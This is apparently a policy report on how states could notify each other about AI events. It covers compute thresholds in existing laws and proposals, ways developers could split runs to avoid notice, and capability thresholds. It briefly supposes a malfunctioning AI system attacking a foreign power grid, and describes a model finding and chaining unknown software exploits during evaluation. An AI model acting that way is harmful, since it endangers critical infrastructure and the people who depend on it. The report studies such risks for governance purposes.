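Notification can reassure the other side about an act that it can see and may fear. For example, a state gives notice of a missile test so that the other side does not mistake it for an attack. The notice has to arrive before the act, so reassurance works best for planned events, and the most important recipients are rivals. Notification can also warn others about a danger that may reach them, such as fallout, a virus or a stolen AI model that criminals are using. The sender has usually not planned the event, and the recipients may have seen nothing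 unusual. The warning should go to everyone at risk, including rivals.

A state preparing an attack has a strong reason to send false reassurance, so the other side needs to be able to check it. False warnings of accidents are less of a worry, because a government gains little by inventing an accident on its own territory. It is much more likely to keep quiet about a real one, so other states need a way to find out for themselves.

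Some events warrant notification both because other countries need to protect themselves and because they might mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. When India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in 2022, it could have told Pakistan in the first minutes that a missile was coming and that it did not mean to attack. India sent no such message, and Alberque and colleagues report that some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was a deliberate provocation or test. Similarly, if a malfunctioning AI system attacked another country's power grid, the victims would need to protect themselves and might think a government had ordered the attack.

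Current proposals for AI are mostly about warning. The system that the United States proposed to China in September 2026 would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Karson and Koh would limit their channel to shared risks, including malfunctions, misuse by non-state groups and theft by third parties, and would use other channels for attacks clearly attributed to a state.

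In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage says that companies' voluntary commitments can be read as attempts to show that their work is benign, but that they have not yet made this credible. Announcing a training run would have the same problem, since the announcement would not show what the model is for.

### Could a notice cause the alarm it is meant to prevent?

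People often compare AI notices with launch notices. There is a serious argument that the comparison fails, at least for training runs:

1. A launch notice reassures the other side because the other side will see the launch anyway. The notice explains something that is about to appear on its radar.
2. Other states may not see a training run. They may see a data centre without knowing what it is computing.
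3. A state cannot misread a run that it does not know about, so the notice has no fear to remove.
4. The notice does give the state a new fact, which is that a rival is about to train a more powerful model. That fact is worrying.
5. The recipient cannot confirm how the rival will use the model, so the notice does not remove the worry that it has caused.
6. A notice of a training run therefore creates alarm, and may lead the recipient to speed up its own work.

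The second premise is weaker than it looks. Rivals already guess from partial evidence, and that evidence is growing. Daley calls a large run a "reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination. Belfield argued in January 2025 that the location of frontier training runs would become increasingly obvious, because a cluster drawing a gigawatt made economic sense only for such runs. That argument now looks too strong, since companies also need very large clusters to run their models for customers. Still, a rival that can see the cluster may well assume it is being used for training.

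Guesses about an event can be more alarming than the truth. Western estimates of the number of troops at the Zapad 2017 military exercise, for example, were probably too high. Belfield makes the related point that governments surprised by a new model from one of their own companies might overreact. But a notice corrects bad guesses only if the recipient can check it or has some reason to trust the sender, and Western governments did not trust the notice they received before Zapad.

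A government that knows its rival could be running a secret project may worry more when it hears nothing, so the assumption behind the third premise, that an uninformed state is calm, may be wrong. Regular notices might help because states would get used to them. Missile launch notices work this way, but a routine missile test usually barely changes the balance of power. Each new frontier run may produce a more powerful model than the last, so notices of these runs might never become routine.

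Notices can alarm people who suspected nothing, but alarm is sometimes the right response. Nobody outside the Soviet Union suspected an accident at Chernobyl until the fallout arrived. An early notice would have frightened people, but it would also have let them protect themselves. This fully answers the concern about alarm for accidents, thefts and AI systems out of control, because the danger exists whether or not anyone announces it.

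Reciprocity only partly explains why states would give notice of training runs. Daley describes advance declarations of runs as reciprocal warning, which would reduce the harm from surprise by giving each side time to respond. He thinks both sides might accept this if neither expected a small lead to last. But a state that believed a large enough lead would be decisive would have little reason to warn the state behind it.

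The argument is therefore a good one against announcing a run to reassure rivals who would not otherwise detect it. It is much weaker for the largest runs and hardly applies to incidents. How much a notice would alarm a rival also depends on what it implies about who is ahead, which formal models of technology races address.

### False alarms and missed events

A broad trigger catches more of the events that matter, but also produces more notices about events that don't. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues measured this tradeoff for outbreaks. An investigator applied WHO's notification chart to 175 past events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern.

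The experts picked out 46 events, and the chart would have produced notices for 44 of them and for 80 of the other 129. Only about a third of the 124 notices would have concerned an event that mattered. This was a paper exercise. In practice, officials may filter out obviously minor events before applying the chart, or hold back a notice for political reasons.

Edelstein and colleagues thought the trade-off was worthwhile because a missed outbreak can do great harm and countries were sending few notices. They warned that it could stop being worthwhile if the number of notices grew.

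To illustrate the same choice for AI, suppose that 200 incidents happen in a year and that other states need to hear about 10 of them.

| Trigger | Important incidents notified | Important incidents missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 9 | 1 | 60 |
| Narrow | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The broad trigger catches three more incidents but produces 55 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing one important incident is worse than about 18 false alarms (55 divided by 3). That seems likely for the theft of a model that can help make a biological weapon, and much less likely for a brief service failure.

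The answer changes if important incidents are rarer, because even a good trigger then produces mostly false alarms. Suppose only 2 of the 200 matter and, as before, each trigger catches the same share of important incidents and wrongly flags the same share of the rest. The broad trigger now produces about 63 false alarms for about 2 useful notices, and the break-even point rises from 18 false alarms to about 95.

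Better wording can improve both columns at once. In the outbreak study, the investigator's answers agreed with the experts' 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but only 58% on whether an event was unusual and 50% on whether it was serious. Edelstein and colleagues suggest defining "serious" and "unusual" more tightly if false alarms become a problem, but they also value the loose wording because it can cover unforeseen threats.

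Another option is to use more than one kind of notice. Gomez and colleagues sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that call only for shared information, and those that need neither. A false alarm does less harm when the notice requires less of a response. Their ten cases were well suited to finding incidents that the criteria miss, but most were notable incidents, so they give little idea of how many false alarms the criteria would raise in daily use.

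Evidence like this can narrow the choice of trigger, but governments still have to decide how much risk they will accept. Daley gives the example of the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union and the United States discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

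## Large training runs as a trigger

Large training runs are suited to prior notice because developers plan them well in advance. Legislators also commonly use training compute to identify frontier models, but most of their laws use it only to decide which companies must publish safety plans or report incidents, and very few require anyone to announce a run.

### Thresholds in law and in proposals

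The main rule in force that uses large training runs as a trigger is in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after the model meets this condition or after it becomes known that it will. The company may argue in its notice that the model is not dangerous despite its size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that legislators aimed this threshold at models at or beyond the frontier of the time. The Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, so the Commission may never hear of a model that an American company keeps for its own use.

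The United States briefly had a higher threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report ongoing and planned training above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, describes the order as the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, traces the high thresholds in later US bills to it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft federal law also uses 10^26.

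California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that many integer or floating-point operations, according to the text reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run for which it has used or "intends to use" that much computing power. The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and they do not include announcing a run. New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, with a minimum cost and a clause on distilled models. In March 2026 legislators dropped both in favour of California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

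The lowest proposed thresholds come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. Its draft treaty, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. States would report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international agency before it starts, and hand over the training code.

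| Rule | Threshold | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Company notifies the Commission within two weeks | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Company reported planned and ongoing training | Revoked in 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety duties, no notice of the run | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety duties, no notice of the run | Enacted |
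| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 | State reports the run before it starts | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | Ban | Proposal |

### What counts as training compute

According to the law journal article, no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the pre-training run that produced the model. If a treaty copied one of the numbers above without saying what that number includes, each state would have to decide for itself what to count.

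Post-training used to be a small addition to pre-training, so leaving it out made little difference to the total. It can now greatly affect what a model can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures that Anthropic published for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was almost the same, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. The tests were not run identically, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the recipient of a notice that covered only pre-training could have learned little from it about which of these models was stronger. California and the EU both include post-training in the total.

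Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. The EU counts the computation that produces it, and California's definition doesn't mention it. This computation alone can reach the EU threshold before training begins. Suppose a model uses 500 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and needs about two operations per parameter. Writing ten trillion tokens then takes 10^13 × 10^12 = 10^25 FLOP, which equals the threshold.

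Compute spent on failed training is harder to count. Suppose a developer trains for 20 days, finds a fault, and resumes from a copy saved on day 10. The ten lost days used compute but added nothing to the finished model, and the usual estimates leave them out. The EU counts activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", which a strict official could read to include them. This matters less for a notice sent before training, because the developer reports the compute it plans to use, which wouldn't include failures.

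In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If the larger model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller one 5 × 10^25, the smaller model falls below a 10^26 threshold even though much of its ability comes from the larger. Counting the larger model's training toward every model distilled from it would make many small models notifiable. If the same company made both models, other states will already have been notified of the larger one. The gap is more serious when a company uses the internet to distil a model from a company in another country, since its own government may have nothing to report.

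The legal definitions do not specify the precision of the operations they count. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit ones, and most do about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs, writes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum thread, that the ratio is about 4.4 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. A developer could therefore report two to four times as many operations for the same chips running for the same time. This difference is small next to the tenfold steps between thresholds, but it could decide whether a run near a threshold requires a notice. A treaty should also state that it means a total and not a speed, because even the CSIS comparison expands FLOPs as operations per second.

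### How long a run takes to reach each threshold

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, performs up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that peak, a cluster of 100,000 H100s does

100,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^19 operations per second.

At this speed, the cluster reaches 10^26 in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, and 10^25 in about 3 days. The same calculation gives the following times for smaller clusters.

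| FLOP | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 292 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 292 days | 29 days |

The 40% figure is an assumption. At 30%, the largest cluster would need 39 days to reach 10^26, and at 50% it would need 23 days. An outsider who can count the chips can therefore still only estimate the total compute within a wide range.

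The table also gives a rough idea of who would have to send notices. At two dollars an hour for an H100, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, 10^25 about $14 million and 10^22 about $14,000. Only a handful of very rich organisations can afford 10^26 FLOP, but a university group or small start-up can afford 10^22, so MIRI's reporting rule would cover much ordinary research. MIRI accepts this because it wants to stop dangerous models from being built at all, and efficiency gains keep making small runs more powerful. If the purpose of notices is to keep governments from being surprised, a threshold this low would create a lot of paperwork about harmless runs.

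### The case for using compute

Defenders of compute thresholds want an easy-to-apply first filter that picks out the models worth a closer look. They don't claim that a large training run is dangerous in itself. The law journal article makes this case at length.

Training compute correlates with performance. As developers use more of it, together with more data and larger models, prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability then seemed to appear suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Either way, compute gives a reasonable first guess about a model's general ability, but not about its particular skills.

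Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, which can be measured, whereas deciding whether a model is dangerous is a matter of judgement. A regulator can check the amount used afterwards against chip and data-centre records. Because frontier runs are so expensive, a high threshold does not affect small companies and academics.

The main argument for basing notification on compute is that a developer can estimate it before training, from how many chips it will reserve and for how long. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, at least in part, so governments that want to hear about a model before it is built have few other measures to choose from.

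California's legislature seems to have had similar reasons. The law requires the Department of Technology to review the definition every year and to prefer definitions that let a developer know early whether it is covered, are simple to apply, and are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Notices between states need similar qualities.

When a threshold serves as a filter, missing a dangerous model that falls below it is worse than requiring an unnecessary notice, and recent evidence suggests that such misses have become much more likely.

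### What the 2026 evidence does to the thresholds

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The LessWrong thread cites a later clarification on Twitter that the figure includes post-training. Several of the strongest models in the world were therefore probably not frontier models under California's definition.

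In early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison recorded the exchange on his blog. Some later models probably were much bigger, but a good part of the progress since then has come without crossing 10^26 FLOP, which few people expected.

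"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and the exceptions may be the models that matter. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 and that training methods found since then cut the requirement by a factor of three. A developer would then still need 10^26 to match it, which would just about reach the threshold. These are an outsider's guesses, and the one about Fable could be too high. Nesov earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 models, then lowered that estimate after Kaplan's post.

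Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let developers get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated these gains at about sixfold a year. The law journal article cites older research that found a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how much compute a developer would need, at each rate, to repeat a result that first took 10^26 FLOP.

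| | Gains of 2.5-fold a year | Gains of sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Falls below 10^25 after | 30 months | 15 months |
| Falls below 10^24 after | 5 years | 31 months |

At the faster rate, a model that would have required notice under a 10^26 rule in one year could be trained with less compute than the EU's threshold little more than a year later. In under three years, it would also fall below the threshold in MIRI's ban.

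The compute needed to reach a given capability may fall more slowly for small developers, because many new methods help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Gains that a leading company measures on its largest runs may therefore overstate the gains available to a laboratory with a thousand chips. Distillation works in the other direction, since a small developer can train on a large model's outputs without paying to train the large model.

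Many proposals for international agreements assume that governments can watch the few clusters large enough to train a dangerous model. If the compute needed keeps falling, someone could train one in more and more places that those proposals don't cover, which alarms backslashN, who started the thread. A notification rule has the same weakness, but missed runs do less damage to it, because governments still learn something if they are notified of most large runs. Under a ban, one missed run may defeat the purpose.

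### How many models each threshold would catch

Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October 2025 that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded California's threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast from April of that year, gave median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, both cumulative totals. Outside estimates generally place GPT-4, from 2023, as the first model above 10^25, so 165 models by the end of 2028 would average about 27 a year, with fewer in the early years and more in the later ones.

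The forecast depends on outside estimates of how much compute companies use. If those estimates have been as far off for other companies as Kaplan found them to be for Anthropic, the true totals will be lower, especially above 10^26.

A foreign ministry could handle even the higher numbers. A few dozen notices a year, from perhaps ten companies, is far fewer than the messages states already handle about aircraft or shipping. The warning in the forecast is about the burden on regulators, who may need to test and inspect each covered model, so a threshold that is too low for licensing could still work for notices.

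### Other ways to draw the line

A fixed threshold goes out of date, and the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, expects that some models above it will be harmless and some below it will become capable enough to matter. The obvious remedy is to update the threshold. California's department can recommend a change, but the legislature must pass it. Under a federal bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. A treaty would be even slower to change if every party had to agree each time, which is presumably why MIRI's draft lets the agency's technical staff modify its thresholds.

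Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what governments want to know. If they want to know about any model as capable as those of 2026, it should fall as algorithms improve, from 10^26 to about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years on the sixfold estimate. If they want to know who is pushing the frontier, it should rise with the largest runs. According to the law journal article, the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At 4.5 times a year, the threshold would reach 2 × 10^27 after two years, about 700 times the falling one. A falling threshold suits notices meant to warn of a danger, while a rising one is probably better for preventing surprise between rivals, who mostly fear whoever is in front.

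A threshold can also be relative. The 2025 forecast considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and found that it would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But developers would need to know the size of the largest run to apply this rule, and companies keep that secret. A simpler version would have each government announce the five largest runs that its own developers plan for the coming year, much like the yearly calendar of exercises under the Vienna Document. This version needs no information about rivals and cannot go out of date. Countries far behind the frontier would announce unimportant runs, but that does no harm.

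Another measure is the size of the cluster. Executive Order 14110 also required reports on computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, as in the example above. A bill in the U.S. Congress uses the same figure to define a covered data centre. A cluster stays in place for years, outsiders can often see it, and better algorithms don't change how many chips it holds. But a data centre is finished only once, and its owner can then train any number of models there without sending another notice. The bill also counts only machines in one place, so two sites of 60,000 chips each would fall outside it even if they trained a single model together.

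Some legislators prefer to set thresholds by cost. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's HB 4668 covers companies that spent $100 million on AI in a year and $5 million on one model. New York discarded a cost floor of $100 million. California's vetoed 2024 bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have covered some fine-tuned models that cost more than $10 million at the market price of cloud computing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars, would have exceeded Michigan's $5 million per-model threshold but fallen short of New York's $100 million floor.

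A spending trigger suits domestic law, where auditors can see the accounts, but it works much worse between states. A company that owns its chips has no rental bill, a government laboratory may not pay market prices, and the same run costs different amounts in California and Guizhou. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, also sorts developers by size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Developer size could be a good way to decide which companies report to their home government, with a different trigger for the notice itself.

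In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, rather than FLOP per run, and pause at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects algorithmic gains that a compute count misses, but companies measure it on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. It also leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that limits on pre-training alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

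The other comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide all their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research into new capabilities and 19% for serving customers. This avoids arguments about where a training run begins and ends. But the data exchange would be periodic, with no event to notify, and it would show a rival a good deal about a company's priorities.

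### Splitting and spreading a run

A developer can split a training run to stay below a notification threshold, as a commander can split a military exercise. The simplest way is to use two data centres, but a rule that counts all the compute behind one model, wherever the chips are, covers this case. Splitting also slows pre-training, because the sites must keep exchanging large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation are much easier to spread across sites, since the machines can work on separate tasks and share results occasionally.

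Splitting a run over time is harder to deal with, partly because companies do it for ordinary reasons. Nesov infers from published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pre-training existing models. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it, adds 3 × 10^25 some months later, and then adds 2 × 10^25 more. On a cumulative count like California's, the model crosses 10^26 during the third and smallest step, which might be a routine update. If each run were counted separately, the company would never have to give notice. A cumulative count is better, but without a further rule, every small addition after the model crosses the threshold would also be notifiable. One option is to require a new notice each time the total doubles.

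Two companies can also split the training between them, and California's wording appears to leave a gap here. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and another trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. The drafters may have intended this, to protect people who make small changes to other companies' models. Between states, the gap would be easy to exploit, especially for a government that can tell its companies what to do. A treaty could place the duty to notify on the state where the last part of the training takes place.

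Some training runs cross borders without any attempt at evasion, such as when an American company trains a model on rented chips in the Gulf. The developer's home government knows the company, and the host state knows the data centre. The accident convention's wording, "jurisdiction or control", would require both to give notice. Duplicate notices are a nuisance, but they are better than neither government giving notice because each is waiting for the other.

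A developer's incentive to evade a compute threshold depends on the consequences of crossing it. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, which gives developers a strong reason to split larger runs. A pure notification rule only requires disclosure, but a company that wants to keep its work secret might still stay under the threshold. Better algorithms make it easier every year to do so and still build a strong model.

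### When the notice should go out

A rule could require notice of a training run at four points: when the developer plans it, when it starts, when its cumulative compute crosses the threshold, and when it ends. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on the 100,000-chip cluster would take about 58 days and reach these points as follows.

| Moment | Day | Who can tell | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Months before | Developer and its suppliers | Plans change, and a decision has no clear date |
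| Start | 0 | Developer, perhaps the cloud company | Size is still an estimate |
| Crossing 10^25 | 3 | Developer | Leaves no visible trace |
| Crossing 10^26 | 29 | Developer | Comes halfway through the run |
| End | 58 | Developer | Training may resume later |

Notice at the planning stage gives others the most time to respond. It also reveals the most, because it shows where a company expects to be in half a year. Some planned runs would be abandoned, and a government that had received several notices of such runs might stop taking the notices seriously or suspect a bluff.

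The crossing of a compute threshold is exact, at least on paper, but it is an odd time to require notice because nothing happens on day 29 that an outsider could see or that changes what the developer is doing. Under the EU rule, if the two weeks for notifying the Commission ran only from the crossing of 10^25 on day 3, the notice could arrive on day 17. The clause about knowing that a model will cross closes most of this gap, since a company that has reserved 100,000 chips for two months knows that it will pass 10^25.

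A notice at the end of a training run can give the actual total compute used, and it still arrives before release if the developer takes time to test the model. But it gives no advance warning of the run. When a model's pre-training is later continued, the developer also decides what counts as the end.

The start of the run is the best of the four, because engineers have to launch the job at a definite moment and the plan is firm by then. MIRI's draft also requires a report before the start, but it lets the run go ahead if the agency has not answered within 30 days, a period the agency can extend. This makes the report an application for a licence. For a run of 10^24 FLOP that takes 7 hours on a large cluster, the wait would be about a hundred times as long as the training. A notice needs no such delay, and a week would probably be enough for an embassy to pass the message on.

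The threshold for such a notice should refer to planned compute, as California's "intends to use" does, because the notice is due before the run starts. Some runs will use more compute than planned. For example, a developer might plan to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP but continue past 10^25 because the results are good. The rule could then require a notice as soon as the developer decides to continue, similar to the Vienna Document's treatment of snap exercises. A company could avoid advance notice by claiming that its plans had been modest, but if its runs repeatedly grew past 10^25 unexpectedly, other governments would have reason to doubt those claims.

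California may soon have its own reason to ask for notice when a training run starts. The recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would require independent testing and verification through all stages of training. Outside testers can't cover every stage unless they know when training begins. A home government that collected this information for its own purposes would already have most of what it needed to notify other states.

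## Crossing a capability threshold as a trigger

Governments can infer less and less about what a model can do from its compute, so a notification rule could refer to abilities directly. Two events might then trigger a notice. A threshold crossing occurs when a model gains an ability on an agreed list, such as being able to help substantially in making a biological weapon. A capability jump occurs when a model turns out much stronger than the trend in earlier models would suggest, whether or not it has any ability on the list.

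A model can cross a capability threshold without a sudden jump, through many small improvements that are each on trend. A model could also jump a year ahead of trend in mathematics and pose none of the listed dangers. Other states would want notice of a crossing mainly to prepare for misuse, and notice of a jump mainly to avoid being surprised by a rival.

### Defining a crossing and a jump

A treaty could define a crossing as the recorded judgement, by a developer or its home government, that a particular model has a listed ability. This gives the event a clear date, which the ability itself lacks because it emerges over weeks of training and testers find it later. In *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, OpenAI announced on 1 September that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds for cyber abilities.

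Defining a jump in capabilities takes a measure, a trend and a margin. Suppose a capability index has risen two points a month for two years, and the last model scored 100. A model four months later should score about 108. If it scores 120, it is 12 points above the trend, or six months ahead. A treaty could require notice of any model more than, say, four months ahead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already includes a similar test. Its threshold for AI research would be met if the pace of progress doubled and automation of research was a plausible cause. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. If better algorithms and more compute together usually gave a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without much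 help from AI. Because the test measures a change in pace, one unusually good model would not meet it.

A definition that compares a new model with the trend is hard to apply because the trend moves. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as "a striking leap in scores" over its predecessor, and released Mythos 5 in June. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR (2026) still judged the advance "roughly on-trend". Mythos 5 looks ordinary if the trend already includes April's leap. A treaty would need a fixed baseline, perhaps one that the parties update each year.

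Tests can also become too easy. METR could not put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do because it had too few hard tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. If one model scores nearly full marks on a test, the next cannot score far above the trend, however strong it is.

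### How a developer decides

Developers usually begin with automated tests, which are cheap to run and easy to repeat. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

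Experts then try the model on realistic tasks. OpenAI's assessors tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a file. These results, together with the automated tests, convinced OpenAI that Astra had crossed the threshold.

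Trials with people are more common in biology, where the question is how much a model helps someone. In 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people with the early steps towards a biological weapon. For its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic recruits experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the results for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In one exercise, 16 participants had 16 hours for a task involving viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 said they could not have finished it without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas.

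Nobody has a formula for deciding from evaluation results whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic states in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will show this. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher biology threshold, but calls these judgements a matter of "vibes" and asks what number would have changed the answer. MCNAIR reviewed the same judgement for the earlier Mythos 5.1 and found that most of it depended on experts seeing the model fail at strategic judgement and original ideas.

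When tests leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can treat the model as if it has. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, according to its *System card* (2025). It could not rule out that the model gave people with basic training serious help towards a weapon, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. It has since treated several other models as having this ability, including Claude Opus 5.

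Anthropic has handled doubt about the higher threshold the other way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 put the model below that threshold, but described the judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. It also put Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". The difference may be reasonable, since the experts saw definite failures. But a notice about novel weapons would probably have been due in June 2026 if doubt counted as a crossing, while none would have been due by the end of November if only a positive finding counted.

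### Comparing the companies' thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies, none of them Chinese, that have published safety policies. Nine of the policies include capability thresholds. The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but the companies define their thresholds in each area differently. The table gives shortened versions of Anthropic's wording as of July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's as of December 2025. OpenAI calls its lower threshold "High". A zero-day attack uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about.

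| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Biology, higher | Replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon with consequences like those of Covid-19 or worse | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel one with no human involved | None |
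| Cyber | None | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: develops zero-day attacks on many well-protected critical systems with no human involved, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's research staff at up to five times the cost, or the pace of progress doubles | High: acts like a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or does all the work of a research team at similar cost |

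A model can cross one company's capability threshold without crossing another's. The clearest case is Astra, whose cyber abilities put it at OpenAI's highest level. A model with the same abilities would not have crossed a threshold at Anthropic, because its policy has none for cyber. Mowshowitz finds the omission "odd, even now", though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to warrant one.

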